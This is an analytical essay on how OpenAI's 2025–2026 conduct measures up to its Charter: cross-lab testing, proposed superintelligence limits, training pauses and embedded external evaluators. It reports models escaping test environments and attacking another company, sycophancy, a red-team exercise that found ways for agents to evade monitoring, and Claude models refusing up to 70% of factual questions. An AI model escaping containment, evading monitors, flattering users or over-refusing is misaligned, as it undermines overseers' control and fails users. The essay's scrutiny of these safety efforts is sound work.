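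OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting some attempts to get around their safeguards. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more errors. Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well behaved overall as its own models, but it found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or weapons. Nearly all the models, with o3 the main exception, sometimes flattered users or endorsed their bad decisions.

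The companies had designed their tests around their own models, so the results are a poor basis for ranking the models. They were more useful for finding weaknesses that each developer had missed. The exercise also fits the Charter's promise to "actively cooperate" better than membership of an industry body does, because OpenAI let a competitor look for faults in its products and publish them. But the models tested were already public, so neither company could use the findings to delay their release. At the start of August, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging a breach of its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing.

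In the second half of 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. One was Encode, whose lawyer Nathan Calvin, who signed Not For Private Gain's November assessment, said in October that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home during dinner. OpenAI wanted his private messages about the reorganisation and about SB 53, a California bill on AI safety. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, reported that OpenAI had asked for a list of everyone it had talked to about the reorganisation, including journalists and former employees.

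Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics. He pointed out that Encode had sided with Musk in court. That is a reasonable ground for asking Encode about its funding, but a much weaker one for demanding messages about a state bill or for questioning the Midas Project, which had not joined the lawsuit. Encode denied that Musk had paid for its work. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

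The Charter does not forbid OpenAI to defend itself in court, and an advocacy group is not obviously one of the "research and policy institutions" it refers to. But small groups cannot easily afford lawyers, and a broad demand for documents may discourage them from working on AI policy. The subpoenas are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's aim of creating a global community to work on the challenges of AGI, because that community would have to include people who disagree with OpenAI.

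### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026 Sam Altman published "Our principles", a statement of five principles for OpenAI's work. It covers many of the same topics as the Charter but does not mention the Charter.

| Subject | Charter, 2018 | "Our principles", 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Actively cooperate with research and policy institutions | Work with companies, governments and society on new risks |
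| Global community | Seek to create one | No such aim, but "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone" |
| Public goods | Provide them to help society on the path to AGI | No general commitment; Foundation money for work on new risks |
| Publishing | Publish less, with safety, policy and standards research more important to share | No commitment; openness about changes in operating principles |
| A rival close to AGI | Stop competing and start assisting | Expected periods of collaboration before going further |
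| Technical leadership | Must be on the cutting edge | No such requirement; a defence of buying huge amounts of computing power |
| Power | Avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power" | Resist concentration and spread access widely |

The 2026 principles broaden cooperation in one respect, by expressly including other companies, but they no longer contain any commitment on publishing, which is a substantial loss. Altman promised to explain when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but he gave no reason for leaving out the publishing commitment or the assist clause.

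In the most interesting sentence, Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure that developers have solved serious safety problems "before proceeding further". He does not promise such periods or name a condition that would start one, and OpenAI would keep its place in the race. But the idea covers the case of two equally advanced laboratories, which the assist clause handles badly. Both could stop and work on the same problem, and a joint pause would require less sacrifice from each than surrender would from one.

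Six weeks later, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, developed the idea in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They called for an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI projects, "including slowing frontier development when needed". This is closer to the Charter's global community than anything in the April principles. They also named building an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals, which would presumably speed up the development that the proposed organisation might have to slow. They argued that researchers need such systems to make enough progress on safety.

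Several news outlets treated the April principles as a replacement for the Charter. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, described the two documents as versions of the same text and reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* (2026) called the change on competition "a 180-degree shift" and counted twelve mentions of AGI in 2018 and two in 2026. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) emphasised the move from long-term risks to economics and political power.

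They were right about the change of emphasis, but OpenAI had not withdrawn the Charter. The day after the principles appeared, Willison (2026) wrote in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the Charter had not changed since at least March 2019. It was still on OpenAI's site in June, and the agreement with California required OpenAI to publish it. OpenAI therefore had two statements of principle, and the Charter, which state officials had made a condition of its structure, still contained the assist clause.

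### Had the trigger been met?

In 2026 some critics argued that the assist clause already applied and that OpenAI should yield to Anthropic. Their conclusion holds only if AGI is likely within about two years, Anthropic is closer to it than OpenAI, and Anthropic is a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project".

Altman's forecasts help in judging how close AGI is. In 2025 he wrote that "Humanity is close to building digital superintelligence", in a post quoted by TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct*. If that is true, AGI is presumably closer still. In June 2026 he and Pachocki expected that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. That would fall short of AGI as the Charter defines it, but a company that expects it would find it hard to dismiss a two-year horizon as unrealistic.

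It is harder to show that Anthropic had the clear lead that the clause requires. By April 2026 investors valued it at about $800 billion, on a par with OpenAI, according to Desmarais, which suggests a close race. A lead of a few months on benchmarks would not prove a clear lead either, since the next release could reverse it.

Anthropic's founders made safety central to their company, and in February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its models. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Department of War soon afterwards. Many people would see Anthropic's refusal as evidence of good values. Others would object to a private company deciding how a democratic government may use its technology, and the Charter contains no criteria for settling that disagreement.

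Opponents of yielding can also cite the Charter, which committed OpenAI to avoiding uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. If OpenAI handed its researchers and computers to Anthropic, one company would hold far more of the world's most advanced AI. Google and the Chinese developers would also stay in the race, and competition authorities might block a merger. These objections are stronger against a full merger than against sharing safety research or agreeing to slow down together, neither of which would require OpenAI to give Anthropic control.

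On balance, the case that the trigger had been met by mid-2026 looks weak, mainly because the two companies were so close. But OpenAI had no public procedure for determining when it had been met. Under an October 2025 agreement, which Willison traced, OpenAI had accepted that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration that it had reached AGI, because Microsoft's money and some of its rights depended on it. OpenAI and Microsoft appear to have dropped that arrangement in April 2026. A similar panel could have judged whether a rival was close enough to AGI for the assist clause to apply. In September 2025, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI what it had done to prepare for carrying out the clause.

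## Shared standards and outside evaluators, July to December 2026

In the second half of 2026 OpenAI's leaders repeatedly asked governments and rival developers to agree on rules for advanced AI. Altman began with a Financial Times op-ed on 1 July, in which he proposed "a US-led international forum", as Wright (2026) reported in *America First*. The forum would set standards, analyse AI's capabilities and risks impartially, and give the technology to countries and companies that follow the rules. The offer of access gives outsiders a reason to join, which his June proposal for an international organisation had lacked. It also makes the forum less like a public good in the Charter's sense, because it would presumably withhold AI from those who stayed out. American leadership might put off China, whose developers would need to be part of any global arrangement.

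Later in July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. By September several industry leaders were calling for a coordinated slowdown, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026). On 21 September, as the UN General Assembly gathered, OpenAI published a paper asking the United States to lead the development of international technical standards. Ruberry's *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (2026) described the plan as a coalition. Constantin's *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (2026) reported that the standards would cover self-improving AI as well as the most advanced models. Two days later Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI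 will slow down* (2026).

The developers reached one agreement that autumn, a White House accord. Altman said that under it they would establish standards and best practices for safety. He called it "much better than nothing" in an interview that Stan (2026) covered in *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*.

### Limits on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman made a more ambitious proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI developers to agree on limits to how much superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) can surpass human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. Constantin (2026) says in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold should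 depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

A shared limit would handle a close race better than the assist clause does, as would the periods of collaboration that Altman had expected in April. But a shared limit fails if one capable developer refuses it, whereas OpenAI would need only one rival's agreement to carry out most of the assist clause.

Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the common measure, following an essay that Pachocki had published on 22 November. A language model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, its average loss over *N* tokens is

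*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*,

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one-half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives the loss of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, as about 0.99, which is a perplexity of about 2.7.

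Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that a model gets most of its intelligence from pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text, and that developers' other methods mostly make use of that intelligence. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, disagreed on 4 December. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), he warned that if developers capped only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for high-scoring outputs, and he thought this might be more dangerous. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had the same loss (prediction error) of about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

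OpenAI's history supports Kaplan. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar pretraining scores. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, still thought the measure was useful for tracking one company's models over time.

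Comparing companies is harder, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 1.00, and the first wrongly looks better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, but Kaplan also objected that each laboratory tests its models on its own code.

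Altman and Brockman left open where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, and what would happen to one that did not. The Charter's trigger was a better-than-even chance within two years, with no way of measuring it, whereas the 2026 proposal has a measure but sets no threshold. Downes (2026), in a comment also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too dismissive, since the principle would require a developer without adequate safeguards to stop. But until someone sets a threshold and checks that developers obey it, each developer can decide for itself that its safeguards are good enough.

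### Are the perplexity scores a public good?

The published scores are a public good in the economic sense, since anyone can read and use them. They also help society "navigate the path to AGI", as the Charter requires, by showing how fast one part of AI development is moving. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, welcomed the release and hoped other companies would follow. Anthropic published its own curve twelve days after OpenAI did.

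OpenAI also gave up some secrecy. Pachocki wrote that the scores would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. In 2023, OpenAI had cited competition when it withheld the technical details of GPT-4. Its 2026 decision to disclose the scores was closer to what readers of the Charter would have expected, although a list of scores reveals far less than a full technical paper.

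The test behind the scores is not public. KIberblick reported that OpenAI measures its models on internal source code, so outsiders cannot reproduce the results or score other companies' models the same way. There is good reason to keep the test secret, because a published test would probably end up in developers' training data, and the scores would then mean little. An independent body could keep a secret test and run every developer's models on it, which would be much closer to the standard OpenAI says it wants.

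### Can a laboratory hold back alone?

OpenAI argues for shared limits on the grounds that a cautious laboratory will otherwise fall behind. Askell and her colleagues had modelled this problem in 2019, and OpenAI could now cite its own experience of it.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing its development of new models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the July incident and to early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have critical capabilities for cyberattacks. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain.

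The second pause began on 20 September, after a model escaped its isolated test environment and reached the internet. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, gives that date and describes a halt to all training and evaluation of OpenAI's top models. Altman spoke to the Security Council three days after the pause began. He and Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

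The pauses do not appear to have badly damaged OpenAI. By late November it had reached GPT-6.2, which Mowshowitz considered a huge leap over GPT-5.2 in pretraining. Both pauses also followed serious failures or warnings inside OpenAI, which gave it reasons of its own to stop. The pauses are therefore weak evidence about whether it would stop for a danger that had not yet caused an embarrassing incident.

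Anthropic's conduct gives OpenAI's argument more support. Hours before the 30 November post, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei acknowledged that he had previously called for 60 days. A laboratory can apparently delay briefly without its competitors' agreement, but may need it for a long delay.

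The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman took OpenAI's employees through three proposals for pacing AI that the industry had discussed. It predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it was to get every frontier developer to agree.

### Outside evaluators inside OpenAI

If developers agreed on limits, someone would have to check that they kept to them. On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Later that month, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such access mattered because testers who see only a finished model could not have caught the July incident, which arose much earlier in development.

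OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's terms for the other two.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Arrangement |
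|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access to versions of the model from during training; a further test of OpenAI's monitoring planned |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a fuller assessment intended for 2027 |
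| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their unedited reasoning. It accepts no payment, but OpenAI pays the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. Transluce can request more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The evaluators can tell the public what they asked for and what OpenAI refused.

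They have less freedom over their findings. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can see it first and request the removal of non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, since Apollo Research had argued that some of the worst risks arise before a model's release. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee receives the full report, so it would see a finding about such a model, but the public would not.

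Apollo accepted a different restriction, under which it may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redaction or refusal affected its conclusions.

In a dispute, Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI and can then appeal to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee is more independent than OpenAI's management, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had dedicated staff to help its part-time members oversee the company. It may struggle to judge a technical argument between OpenAI's researchers and an evaluator.

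Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet existed for such work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

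The pilot clearly fits the Charter's promise to cooperate actively with research institutions, and it goes further than the 2025 exchange of tests with Anthropic because evaluators can examine models before release. It does not fulfil Altman's September promise. Goodfire's independence is also in question. Mowshowitz thought its role looked much like contract work and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

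Earlier work by METR suggests that outside researchers can find important problems even with limited access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which two outside researchers found several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. They also learned that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every such run of its most capable models.

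### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October, between Altman's promise and the start of the pilot, OpenAI announced that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

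The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI maintained that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

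The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can legitimately punish a leak of sensitive information, even to an evaluator it trusts, and an employee who works with that evaluator needs some discretion over what to share. But whichever account is right, the dispute could weaken the assessments. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Employees will be less helpful if they think they could be fired for speaking frankly, so OpenAI needs to make clear what its staff may say.

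### Withholding findings on cryptography

OpenAI and Anthropic have also cooperated in keeping research secret. Both had told the US government about weaknesses they found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects private messages and payments. In December, Digg summarised a New York Times report that the National Security Agency had asked the companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

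The companies wrote in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December 2026 that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They considered the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public and announced no pause.

This is the clearest case since GPT-2 of OpenAI withholding research for the reason predicted in the Charter. But people who maintain encryption elsewhere cannot repair a weakness they do not know about. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. The Charter's emphasis on sharing safety research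 also suggests that OpenAI should eventually release enough for others to protect themselves.

### The verdicts of autumn 2026

In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor writing for the AI Now Institute, examined whether the different legal structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google affected what they did. Lévesque concluded that all three settle conflicts between mission and money "in favor of financial interest". The September pause and the perplexity scores are partial exceptions, since OpenAI accepted some competitive harm in both cases. But these were much smaller sacrifices than the assist clause would require, and OpenAI is reportedly preparing to go public in 2027 or sooner.

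The *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October, grades the company on its duties under the law and its agreement with California. It finds that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. On 9 September, about six weeks before the state's deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, as its second director without a seat on the company's board. The other nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still served on both boards.

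The report card criticises OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams in about two years and objects that the company's own reforms are still voluntary. It also records that after the July incident OpenAI asked California's governor to add shutdown controls and independent audits to SB 53, the state's AI safety law. This is a constructive answer to the criticism, because audits required by law would not depend on OpenAI's continued goodwill.

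Not For Private Gain made a similar point about outside testing in September. OpenAI's older safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, provides for third parties to evaluate its models and test its safeguards. A second policy, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and European rules, provides only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". OpenAI has more legal exposure under this weaker commitment, because it risks penalties under SB 53 for breaking the second policy.

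The restructuring agreements require OpenAI PBC to report annually on progress toward the mission. The campaign wanted OpenAI to use this report to confirm that it still stood by the assist clause and to answer the campaign's question about preparing for it. The first report was still due when the campaign wrote. The report has to cover the mission rather than the Charter, so OpenAI could arguably satisfy the agreements without mentioning the clause. A useful answer would identify who at OpenAI estimates a rival's chances of reaching AGI, what evidence they use, and who can order the company to stop competing.
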